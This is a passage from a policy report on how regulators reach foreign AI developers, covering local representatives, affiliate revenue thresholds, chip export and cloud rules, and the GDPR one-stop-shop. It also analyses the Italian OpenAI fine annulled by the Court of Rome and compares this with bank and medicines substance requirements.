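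The representative also has little to lose. For high-risk systems, the Act allows penalties against a representative that neglects its own duties, but for general-purpose models, the article on fines mentions only the provider. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is stricter. It requires a foreign platform to give its legal representative the necessary powers and sufficient resources, and authorities can hold the representative liable for the platform's breaches. Adding those two rules to the AI Act would improve it considerably, but a liable representative would probably charge the developer more and ask it for an indemnity. The developer would then bear the cost without moving any decisions to Europe.

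### South Korea's thresholds and its experience with agents

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Cooley (2026), it applies to AI systems outside the country if they affect Korean users or markets. Foreign companies with no address or business office in Korea may need a domestic representative. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, written for American exporters, gives three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

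- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year.

A company may also need a representative if the science ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to suspend or correct something. An article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the thresholds exempt all but the largest technology companies. That seems too harsh, because a company with $7 million in AI revenue is not especially large. The user threshold also covers a popular chatbot that earns nothing, which a test based only on revenue would miss.

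According to the legal publisher Chambers, the company must name its representative in writing and report the appointment to the ministry, and the representative must have a Korean address. The representative submits the results of the company's safety work, asks the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact, and helps keep the required documents accurate. When the government published its draft decree in 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that a Korean corporation or law firm could take the job. The International Trade Administration advises American companies to set up a "credible local compliance interface", but neither the thresholds nor the address rule requires proof that the representative understands the technology.

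If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, the Act treats the foreign company as the offender, so the company cannot shift the blame to a representative that exists only on paper. But the fines are small. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) gives a maximum of 30 million won, and for high-impact AI a company is fined only if it first ignores a corrective order. The same maximum applies to a company that fails to appoint a representative. At the exchange rate above, that is about $20,000, or 0.003 percent of the revenue that triggers the duty. The ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths.

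Since 2019, South Korea has required large foreign internet companies to appoint a domestic agent for data protection. Many chose law firms or small agent companies, and Korean lawmakers complained that some of these were little more than an address. Under an amendment in force since October 2025, a foreign company that has set up or controls a Korean subsidiary must appoint that subsidiary as its agent, and must supervise whatever agent it uses.

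The change replaces an outsider with part of the company's own group, which at least has regular contact with headquarters. But a subsidiary may still lack knowledge or power. One that sells advertising, for example, may know no more about how its parent handles personal data than the law firm did.

The AI Basic Act took effect without a similar rule. It also requires a representative only from companies without a Korean address or business office, so a foreign developer might avoid this duty by opening a small sales office in Seoul. The law would still cover the developer, but the ministry could have to deal with sales staff instead of a representative with specific duties.

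### Counting affiliates in California and New York

California and New York do not require frontier developers to have local offices or staff either. Their laws do address one way a corporate group could otherwise avoid the rules, which is to keep the company that trains the model small. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers are still registering for it in early December 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) says that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027.

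Both laws cover developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 calculations. They impose extra duties on a "large frontier developer". According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's law uses this term for a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. California uses the same threshold, including affiliates' revenue. It defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner, even through a chain of other companies.

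Suppose a group puts its researchers and models in LabCo, which earns nothing, and sells subscriptions worth $2 billion a year through SalesCo. LabCo alone would fall far below the revenue threshold, but both states add SalesCo's revenue to its own. LabCo is therefore a large frontier developer and has to publish a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Putting a Bermuda holding company between the two would not change this, because indirect control also counts.

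However, counting an affiliate's revenue does not make the affiliate responsible. LabCo still has to publish the framework and report incidents. If LabCo breaks the law and has no money, the state would need another legal basis to make SalesCo pay. The fines are also modest for a company of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

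A revenue threshold also misses a well-funded developer that has nothing to sell yet. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors and spend it on training a frontier model while having no revenue. In New York it would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, because those duties apply to every frontier developer. But it would not have to register or publish a safety framework, even though its model might be just as dangerous as that of a developer with more revenue.

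New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, and California normally allows 15 days. A developer needs competent people to recognise and describe an incident that quickly, but they can work anywhere. Neither reporting duty lets a state employee pause a model. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that New York's governor had raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch". This requirement would bring New York closer to a test of decision authority, but the switch would be useful to a regulator only if someone the regulator can reach is willing to use it.

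### Making the company the trigger

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie proposal, would use a company's spending to decide whether it is regulated. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A laboratory that met this threshold would be covered even if it had no revenue and had not finished its first model.

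They argue that the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to a model's danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding although it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers can also make a model more capable by giving it more time to work on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. A rule aimed at the whole company can cover risks that don't come from any particular model, such as letting a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, failing to notice a saboteur on staff, or quietly abolishing an internal safety check.

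The obvious way around a spending threshold is to divide the spending. A group that spends $1.5 billion could give five affiliates $300 million each, and none of them would reach $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the problem and point to tools that American courts and regulators already use:

- Under veil piercing, a court ignores the legal separation between a company and its owners.
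- In bankruptcy, substantive consolidation pools the assets and debts of related companies.
- The integrated enterprise test in labour law treats companies as one employer if, for example, they share management and run their operations together.
- Banking regulators use common control tests to decide which companies belong to the same group.

They expect the tools to work even better for AI, because only five to ten American companies are at the frontier and people would notice if one of them suddenly split up. That is a good point about the largest companies, but the tools are not equally useful. Courts usually pierce the veil only after somebody proves abuse, which can take years, whereas a control test written into the law applies from the start. The sample wording covers "an individual or entity" and has no control test, so a legislature would be wise to borrow California's affiliate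 definition.

The proposal is mainly about which companies to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention several possible duties for those companies without endorsing any, including independent auditors for risky decisions and a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. A chief risk officer would give a regulator a named person to question, but for a foreign regulator that person might be on another continent, and the board could overrule them.

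A $1 billion threshold also exempts small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could become a serious weakness if models well behind the frontier can help people build biological weapons, and say they don't have a very good answer to it. The small malicious operator in Nussbaum's offshore example would fall far below the threshold.

### Federal action against the state laws

The federal government has tried to weaken state AI laws but has not yet replaced them with a comparable safety law. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) describes the president's December 2025 order to crack down on state laws. The order could direct federal lawyers to challenge these laws in court but could not repeal them, and SB 53 took effect a few weeks later.

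A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). For a developer with its staff and computers in the United States, the power to block models would do far more than a rule about affiliates, because the government could enforce it directly.

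New York has continued to prepare for January. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September, so it may struggle to investigate a complicated corporate group in its first year.

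### Treating a subsidiary as its parent

American export controls on AI chips can treat a foreign subsidiary as if it were in its parent's country, however real its office is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, set out the rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips to any business, wherever it is located, that has its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China.

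BIS issued the guidance on 31 May 2026, but the requirement dates from November 2023. Confusion arose because the Biden administration moved part of it into a broader rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the broader rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in May 2026 that this announcement could not formally take effect until the administration submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). In June 2026, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* confirmed that the requirement covers both loose chips and equipment containing them.

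Confusion about enforcement may have helped Chinese AI companies get around chip export controls. Quartz (2026) reported on whether they had bought Nvidia's Blackwell processors without the required licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that they had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way. If the claim is right, a year of doubt about enforcement helped the subsidiaries more than any corporate structure did.

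Under this rule, a foreign subsidiary is now of little use to a group headquartered in China. The Singapore subsidiaries that legally bought AI services from OpenAI and Google could not receive advanced chips unless the seller had a licence, even if they hired 500 engineers there. A Cayman parent does not help either, because the rule depends on where the headquarters is, not where the company is registered.

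The burden falls mostly on sellers. Rosenbaum and Levitt advise them to investigate each customer's corporate structure and headquarters location. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, a seller can be liable even if it did not know who the customer's ultimate parent was. That gives sellers a strong reason to ask, and the US government can punish them more easily than a Chinese parent. The guidance was more lenient about chips that had already arrived, which genuine data centre operators could keep using until further notice.

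An authority still has to decide where a company's headquarters is. That is easy for Alibaba but was harder for Manus after it moved to Singapore. If the founders run the company from Singapore but the main investors and engineers are in China, an address on a form is not enough to establish where the headquarters is. The authority would have to look at who makes the important decisions and where, as a tax authority does when it applies a directed and managed test. Looking through a subsidiary therefore still requires an examination of substance, but at the top of the group.

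A government can instead apply its rules to a company based on who owns it. In September 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to foreign businesses they own. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule covered any foreign business in which such companies together owned at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. For example, it would cover a business owned 30 percent by one blacklisted company and 25 percent by another. An ownership test is easier to apply than one based on the location of a headquarters, but it is also easier to avoid, since one of the owners in this example could sell a 6 percent stake in the business.

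BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. Governments might also bargain away a safety rule aimed at foreign parent companies in negotiations about unrelated issues.

### Duties on cloud providers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often avoid the chip controls by renting chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy advanced chips legally and let a laboratory in Beijing use them over the internet.

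BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to a group headquartered in China, Macau or another listed country. A data centre that starts serving such a group later also needs a licence. Those already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

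The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources and work as a unified whole. A customer that rents 5 million units in each of three linked centres is over the threshold, with 15 million, but if the centres are not linked, each one is below it. The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products or posts, so a data centre may have to work out what its customer is using the chips for.

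The November rule also reverses the usual treatment of subsidiaries. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because it sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Two data centres in Singapore can therefore face different rules depending on who owns them.

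BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. This is the closest thing in AI policy to the pressure that made Cayman and Bermuda adopt their tax tests. But its aim is national security, and BIS (2026) describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting around existing limits on American technology. The threat would not apply to an ally with weak safety rules but careful controls on Chinese customers.

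Governments could also enforce AI safety rules through cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those that trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. A stronger rule could bar cloud companies from serving frontier developers that hadn't registered with a safety regulator, and require them to cut off any developer that ignored an order to withdraw a model. The regulator could then stop the model without reaching anyone at the developer, because courts can reach the cloud company's buildings, staff and bank accounts.

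A cloud company would be a poor substitute for the developer in other respects. It knows who pays the bill and how many chips they use, but it usually cannot tell whether a model has passed its safety tests or explain why an incident happened. Cutting off a widely used model could also disrupt hospitals and other customers that depend on it, so a regulator might hesitate to order it. Some developers also own their data centres, so no cloud company could cut them off.

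## Can opening a local subsidiary take an AI company out of a regulator's reach?

Under EU data protection law it can, because an office in one member state changes which authority may act against the company. A foreign company with no EU office may have to answer to the authority in every country where it has users. Once it has a qualifying office, one authority takes the lead, and in most cross-border cases the others can no longer fine the company on their own. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine against OpenAI because the company's Irish subsidiary had become a qualifying office before the Italian authority finished its case.

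The law still applies to the company after the change, and the lead authority can still fine it, but the company has had some choice over who investigates it. In return, it should make real decisions at its local office. This arrangement is an existing example of a substance test attached to a benefit.

### One lead authority

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. It covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, including free services. By default, each country's data protection authority enforces it on its own territory. This default applied to OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT. According to Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (2023), the company had clashed with the Italian and Spanish authorities by September 2023, and the latest complaint had come from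 Poland.

For cases that affect people in several countries, the GDPR replaces this default with the one-stop-shop. The authority in the country of the company's main or only establishment becomes the lead authority and the company's sole point of contact. Other authorities can act alone only if the case concerns just their own country, they need urgent provisional measures, or the lead authority declines the case.

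The lead authority still has to send the other affected authorities a draft decision, and they can object. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, can settle the dispute. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the Board required a substantially higher fine against WhatsApp after several authorities objected to an Irish draft decision.

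Registering a company does not by itself create an establishment. Under the GDPR, an establishment involves the "effective and real exercise of activity through stable arrangements", whether the company uses a branch or a subsidiary. A small sales office could meet this test, but a subsidiary that exists only on paper would not. A stricter test applies to the main establishment.

### What a main establishment has to decide

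The GDPR defines a company's main establishment as its "place of central administration" in the EU, roughly its regional head office. The exception is when another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data and can have those decisions carried out, in which case that office is the main establishment. This wording left unclear whether a large regional head office in Dublin would still count if people in California took every decision about data. In October 2023 the French authority asked the Board to answer that question.

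The Board answered on 13 February 2024 that it does not. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024), the authorities should work through these steps:

1. Identify the particular use of data at issue and the company responsible for it.
2. Find out where in the EU that company has establishments.
3. Take the regional head office, if there is one, as the starting point.
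4. Ask whether that office decides on the purposes and means of this use of data, and has the power to have its decisions implemented.
5. If it does not, ask the same about the company's other EU offices.
6. If no EU office passes, treat the company as having no main establishment for this use of data. The one-stop-shop does not apply, and any national authority can act.

Suppose an AI company with offices in Dublin and Paris wants to improve a model by training it on users' conversations. Someone has to decide on that purpose and on the means, including which conversations to use, how to filter out names and how long to keep the text. If the Dublin office makes these decisions and engineers in San Francisco have to follow them, the Irish regulator is the lead authority. There is no lead authority if staff in San Francisco make the decisions and the Dublin office writes the privacy notice.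 The test applies to each use of data separately, so the same company could have a lead authority for its billing records but none for its training data.

The company carries the burden of proof. It can point to its internal records of how it uses data, its privacy policy and other evidence, and the authorities can demand more or reject the claim. The authority that collects the evidence must share its conclusion with the others, which can take a disagreement to the Board, so the country that hosts the office cannot settle the matter alone. But the company itself writes the internal records and the privacy policy, the two documents the Board names. Like the board minutes in the tax tests, they can mislead by naming the person who signed a decision when someone else made it.

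One of the Board's two main reasons comes from the law's drafting history. The European Commission's first draft would have allowed a company to have a main establishment in the EU even if nobody there took the relevant decisions, but the legislators deleted that part. Several governments had wanted to define main establishment by place of incorporation, but the Council chose place of central administration.

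A lead authority is useful because it is close to the people who control what the company does, and this would apply equally to AI safety. It can inspect their office, question them and send orders to someone able to carry them out. If those people are in another part of the world, having a single point of contact mainly reduces the company's correspondence with regulators.

The opinion comes close to requiring decision authority as this reference uses the term, but the Board did not discuss a parent company that lets its subsidiary decide and then overrules it or replaces its managers. A Dublin office could have a good record of implemented decisions because it had never made one that the parent disliked.

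### Companies with only one office

The Board's test for a main establishment is also limited to companies with establishments in more than one member state, which matters for young AI companies. A company with one EU office has a "single establishment", which can also qualify for the one-stop-shop. The Board repeatedly set that case aside and did not decide whether a single office must also take the decisions about data.

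Read literally, the rules might give a company Ireland as its lead authority if its only EU office is in Dublin, even if that office decides nothing. If the company then opened a second office in Paris, it would have to show that one of the two took the decisions, and it could lose the benefit of having a lead authority. This weaker test for a smaller presence is hard to reconcile with the Board's point about being close to the decision-makers. Many foreign developers will arrive in Europe with only one office, as OpenAI did.

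### OpenAI's Irish subsidiary and the Italian fine

The order of events decided the OpenAI case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, with no EU office |
| 20 March 2023 | A bug shows some users the titles of other people's chats and may expose payment details |
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI reports the breach to the Irish authority |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI forms its Irish subsidiary |
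| 30 March 2023 | The Italian authority temporarily bans OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy |
| 11 April 2023 | It suspends the ban on nine conditions |
| 26 January 2024 | It notifies OpenAI of formal charges |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Italian authority fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 18 March 2026 | The Court of Rome annuls the decision |

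The breach report shows how early OpenAI began treating the Irish authority as its regulator. OpenAI had 72 hours to notify the competent authorities of the breach, which potentially affected 440 people in Italy, but it told only the Irish one and expected it to inform the rest. OpenAI later defended this choice by pointing to its Irish subsidiary. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Italian authority replied that the subsidiary did not yet exist when OpenAI sent the report. Forming it a day later could not help either, because an establishment has to be a concrete, lasting operation, not just paperwork.

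OpenAI's Dublin office was small at first. Fortune counted nine vacancies there in September 2023, including a senior lawyer, a privacy programme manager, a privacy software engineer, and policy and media staff. Some of these employees could have done real work on data protection, but the advertisements don't show whether any of them could have stopped engineers in California from using a dataset. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* described OpenAI's plan to make the Irish company legally responsible for European users' data from 15 February 2024, and reported experts' doubts about continuing American influence.

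The Irish authority recognised the subsidiary's status on the same date, so the subsidiary had no record yet as the company responsible for ChatGPT's European users. The authority could look at the subsidiary's staff and plans, but not at how it had behaved in a dispute with its parent.

The Italian charges covered the launch period. The authority found that OpenAI had not reported the breach to it, had not identified a legal basis for training on personal data before launch, had informed people poorly and had not checked users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had not properly run a public information campaign, one of the nine conditions from April 2023. Besides the fine, the authority ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

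By November 2024 the Italian authority accepted that Ireland was OpenAI's lead authority. It argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before 15 February 2024, and it sent Ireland only those it considered ongoing. These probably concerned ChatGPT's false statements about people, which were among the original charges but not among the infringements the Italian authority punished.

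### What the court did not examine

The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) relies on the Irish authority's recognition of OpenAI's subsidiary and treats the subsidiary as the company's single establishment from the date of that recognition. The court did not examine where OpenAI took its decisions. It made no findings about the subsidiary's staff, about who chose the training data, or about whether anyone in Dublin could overrule a manager in California. The judgment also doesn't describe the evidence behind the recognition or mention the Board's 2024 opinion, which the Board adopted two days before Ireland recognised the subsidiary.

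The Italian authority had conceded Ireland's status, so the two sides were arguing about which infringements Ireland's role covered. The 2024 test also may not have applied, because OpenAI Ireland was a single establishment. The case is therefore poor evidence that an empty office is enough, but it does show that one authority's recognition can end another authority's case without any court checking the substance behind that recognition.

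The judgment cites two rulings of Italy's Court of Cassation that apply tests of substance to decide when the Italian authority can impose penalties. In one, an Italian company had full and direct autonomy over the data. In the other, a foreign company had a stable organisation in Italy that carried on real activity, even if minimal. The judge cited them to show that OpenAI had no comparable presence in Italy, and did not consider which description fitted OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary.

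### Why the Italian authority lost

The court's reasoning rests on the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019). The French and Swedish authorities had asked what happens when a company moves or creates its main establishment during a case. The Board decided that the competent authority can change until the final decision, rather than being fixed when the complaint is filed, the investigation starts or a formal procedure opens. A company that creates an establishment in the EU before that decision gains the one-stop-shop, and the other authorities must transfer their pending cases to the new lead authority.

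The Italian authority read the opinion more narrowly. Because the Board had written that the question "mainly" concerned infringements that continue over time, the authority concluded that jurisdiction over a finished infringement did not move. The court disagreed. It reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the Board used the word because a company is more likely to move during a long infringement than a short one.

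The judge also objected that identifying the competent authority would require first deciding whether each infringement had ended, which is part of the dispute. For example, a developer that trains a model without a legal basis may stop breaking the law when training ends, or may keep breaking it for as long as it offers the model. Under the Italian approach, two authorities could end up handling parts of the same case.

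The Italian authority also argued that the rules in force when OpenAI acted should determine who could punish it. The judge answered that the rules had stayed the same while the facts had changed, because OpenAI now had an establishment in the EU. Other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland, which the court took as confirmation of its reading.

The court decided the case on the Italian authority's lack of jurisdiction. It did not rule on OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, which left undecided whether the company broke the law. The ruling came from a single first-instance judge. PPC Land reported in June 2026 that the authority could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, and it is not clear whether it did.

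### Who can judge the launch of ChatGPT now?

Lawyers disagree about the effect of the annulment. According to *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a note by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the case moves to Ireland, where the Irish authority will presumably deal with the original charges.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that Ireland can act on OpenAI's conduct at launch. A lead authority gets its power from a company's establishment on its territory, and that conduct ended before OpenAI had one in Ireland. The court explained how Italy lost jurisdiction over the case but not how Ireland could have gained it. If Christakis and Monga are right, no authority can act on the launch period for the EU as a whole. They think the question is open enough to send to the EU's Court of Justice.

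The breach report is their strongest example. OpenAI's deadline for notifying the Italian authority passed on 23 March 2023, the day before it founded its Irish subsidiary. It is hard to see how opening a Dublin office afterwards could make Ireland responsible for that notification.

The Board's 2019 opinion supports the opposite conclusion. It provides for the new lead authority to take over every pending case and use the evidence the first authority gathered. One of the Board's stated aims was to reduce the risk that no authority would consider itself responsible. A court that relies on this opinion to take a case away from Italy also has good reason to follow it in sending the case to Ireland. OpenAI would find it awkward to resist, since it told the Court of Rome that only the Irish authority was competent. But the Board's opinion is not legislation, and a company facing a large fine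 might try the argument anyway.

Even if there is a gap, it may be partial. Under the GDPR's default rule, Ireland's regulator could always have acted over what happened to people in Ireland. It is doubtful whether it can punish what happened to people in Italy, Poland or Spain before February 2024.

In practice, OpenAI has gone unpunished for the launch period. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Italian fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about that period, although authorities in France, Spain, Poland and Germany had also opened investigations. The 2023 ban was more effective, as OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to refuse the use of data for training, and an age check within weeks. The Italian authority had no local office to visit and its fine did not stand, but it could still get the product changed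 because it could threaten access to the Italian market.

### The DeepSeek example

Christakis and Monga apply the court's reasoning to a hypothetical involving DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has no EU office and is under parallel investigation by about a dozen European authorities. In the hypothetical, DeepSeek opens an EU office and gets it recognized a month before one of these authorities would fine the company. Under the court's reasoning, that fine would be invalid and the other authorities would have to stop their cases. If the host country could not punish conduct that had ended before the office opened, opening the office would have ended the cases for good.

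The example is hypothetical, and the manoeuvre would not be easy. Under the 2019 opinion, a company must prove that its move is real and lasting, and authorities should watch for artificial moves. If DeepSeek opened offices in two member states while its managers in China kept deciding how to use data, it should fail the 2024 test and gain nothing. A single office would be safer for the company, because the Board has not said how much decision-making must take place there.

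A company would also need a host country willing to recognise its office, and would prefer a lenient one. Critics have long accused Ireland of leniency. According to noyb, a privacy campaign group cited by PPC Land, Ireland had collected only 0.6 percent of the fines it had announced against large companies, with billions still under appeal. The courts are partly responsible for long appeals, so the figure is a poor measure of how willing the authority is to act.

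Ireland's recent record on AI is better than that figure suggests. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that in June 2024 the Irish authority got Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later, with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the authority asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on EU users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. A lead authority can therefore act quickly and effectively. The danger in the one-stop-shop is that if the lead authority does not want to act, the others can do little more than object to its draft decisions or take temporary emergency measures.

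### A rule that always finds a regulator

The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, also uses the term "main establishment", but has a different rule for companies whose decision-makers are outside the EU. It puts one member state in charge of each cloud provider, data centre, search engine, social network and some other digital businesses. This is the country where the company predominantly takes its decisions about managing cybersecurity risks. If there is no such country in the EU, it is the one where the company carries out its cybersecurity operations. If no EU country meets that test either, it is the one where the company has its largest EU office by number of employees.

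The table compares the two laws for an American company that takes its data and security decisions in the same place.

| Where the company decides and works | Lead authority under the GDPR | Country in charge under NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in Paris; largest EU office in Dublin | France | France |
| Decisions in California; security team in Warsaw; largest EU office in Dublin | None | Poland |
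| Decisions and security team in California; 30 sales staff in Dublin and 20 in Paris | None | Ireland |
| Decisions and security team in California; only EU office in Dublin | Unsettled | Ireland |

NIS2's first test is a good model for AI safety because it specifies which kind of decision counts. The EU's Digital Services Act instead uses the location of the head office that exercises the principal financial functions and operational control, but an AI developer's finance director may work far from the people who decide whether to release a model.

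The fallbacks instead guarantee that some country is in charge, which is sensible because someone must be able to respond to a cyberattack. But they also mean that a company loses nothing by keeping every important decision outside the EU. The company in the third row could move from Irish to French supervision by hiring eleven more sales staff in Paris. Madeira's experience suggests that companies will make such hires when the benefit is large enough.

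The GDPR is stricter, but its penalty for failing the test is that the company faces all the other authorities at once, which is a threat only if they are willing and able to act. If most of them have two specialists and no interest in AI, the company may prefer to fail the test.

### Granting the benefit in AI law

The EU's AI Act largely avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the European Commission supervises their providers itself, so a developer cannot change its regulator by choosing Dublin over Paris. But countries outside the EU might agree to recognise one another's AI supervision, or a federal country might let one state lead supervision. They would then have to decide when an office in one place entitles a developer to be supervised only by the regulator there.

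Regulators should examine the office before granting the benefit. The developer would have to show which safety decisions local staff make, and the other authorities should be able to see the evidence and object, since the host country may be lenient to attract the jobs. A new office is harder to assess because it has no history. The tax tests address this for high-risk intellectual property by requiring proof that local people controlled the asset in the past. An AI law could similarly make the status provisional for a year, with the other authorities keeping their powers until the office has made some real decisions.

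The GDPR's practice of judging each use of data separately would also work well for AI developers. A developer might run incident response from London but decide on releases in San Francisco. The British regulator could then lead on incidents without gaining or claiming authority over releases.

The law also has to settle which authority deals with conduct from before the office opened, and each solution has a drawback. If the new lead authority takes over everything, the developer faces only one case, but it has chosen its regulator after the conduct took place. The law would at least have to state that the new lead can punish earlier conduct affecting people in other countries. If each authority keeps the infringements that have ended, the court's objection applies again. It can also be unclear whether an infringement has ended, because a developer that skipped a safety evaluation may have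 broken the law only on release day, or on every day it has offered the model since.

Setting the cut-off at formal charges looks better. An authority that had already notified charges would keep its case, and everything else would move to the new lead authority. Italy notified OpenAI of its charges twenty days before Ireland recognised the subsidiary, so the Italian case would have survived. Authorities might rush out weak charges when they heard that an office was about to open, but that is the smaller problem because courts can dismiss weak charges and have no way to revive a case that no authority has the power to bring.

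Under the Board's 2019 opinion, the first authority's earlier actions keep their legal basis after a case is transferred to a new lead authority. An AI law should state explicitly that an emergency order to withdraw a model stays in force until the new lead authority has examined the danger and lifted the order. Otherwise a developer could put the model back on the market by renting an office that changes its lead authority.

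## How do bank and medicines regulators make sure that local managers have real power?

Bank and medicines regulators check what particular people know, control and answer for, not just how many local staff a company has. After Brexit, EU supervisors made banks moving business from London put traders, risk managers and decision-makers in their EU subsidiaries. Britain holds named bank executives responsible for specific parts of the business. EU medicines law requires every drug company to have someone living in the EU who runs its safety monitoring and is available at any hour. These rules are closer than the tax tests to what an AI regulator needs, because they exist to prevent harm. But they apply to companies that need a licence to do business, and AI developers don't need one.

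### Moving out of London

Before Brexit, a firm with a British financial licence could serve clients throughout the EU. That right ended when the United Kingdom left the single market on 1 January 2021, so firms that wanted to keep their EU clients generally needed a licence from an EU country. The cheapest way to get one would have been to set up a small subsidiary in Dublin or Frankfurt that outsourced nearly all its work back to London.

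The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national securities regulators, told them in May 2017 to reject such applications. ESMA's *General principles to support supervisory convergence* contains nine principles, several of which concern power inside the firm:

- A firm can outsource tasks but not responsibility for them. It must understand the outsourced work well enough to judge its quality, and be able to demand changes.
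- The substance of decision-making has to stay in the EU. Risk assessment, compliance and IT controls need special scrutiny, and in some cases must stay too.
- Local directors and senior managers need effective power over the firm's compliance with EU law, even if it belongs to an international group.
- Key executives should work in the country full-time, or for as much time as their role requires.
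- Regulators must be able to see the data and inspect the outsourced work on site without anyone else's permission.

Regulators also had to ask why a firm had chosen their country and whether another regulator had already turned the firm down. These questions make it harder for firms to seek out a lenient regulator.

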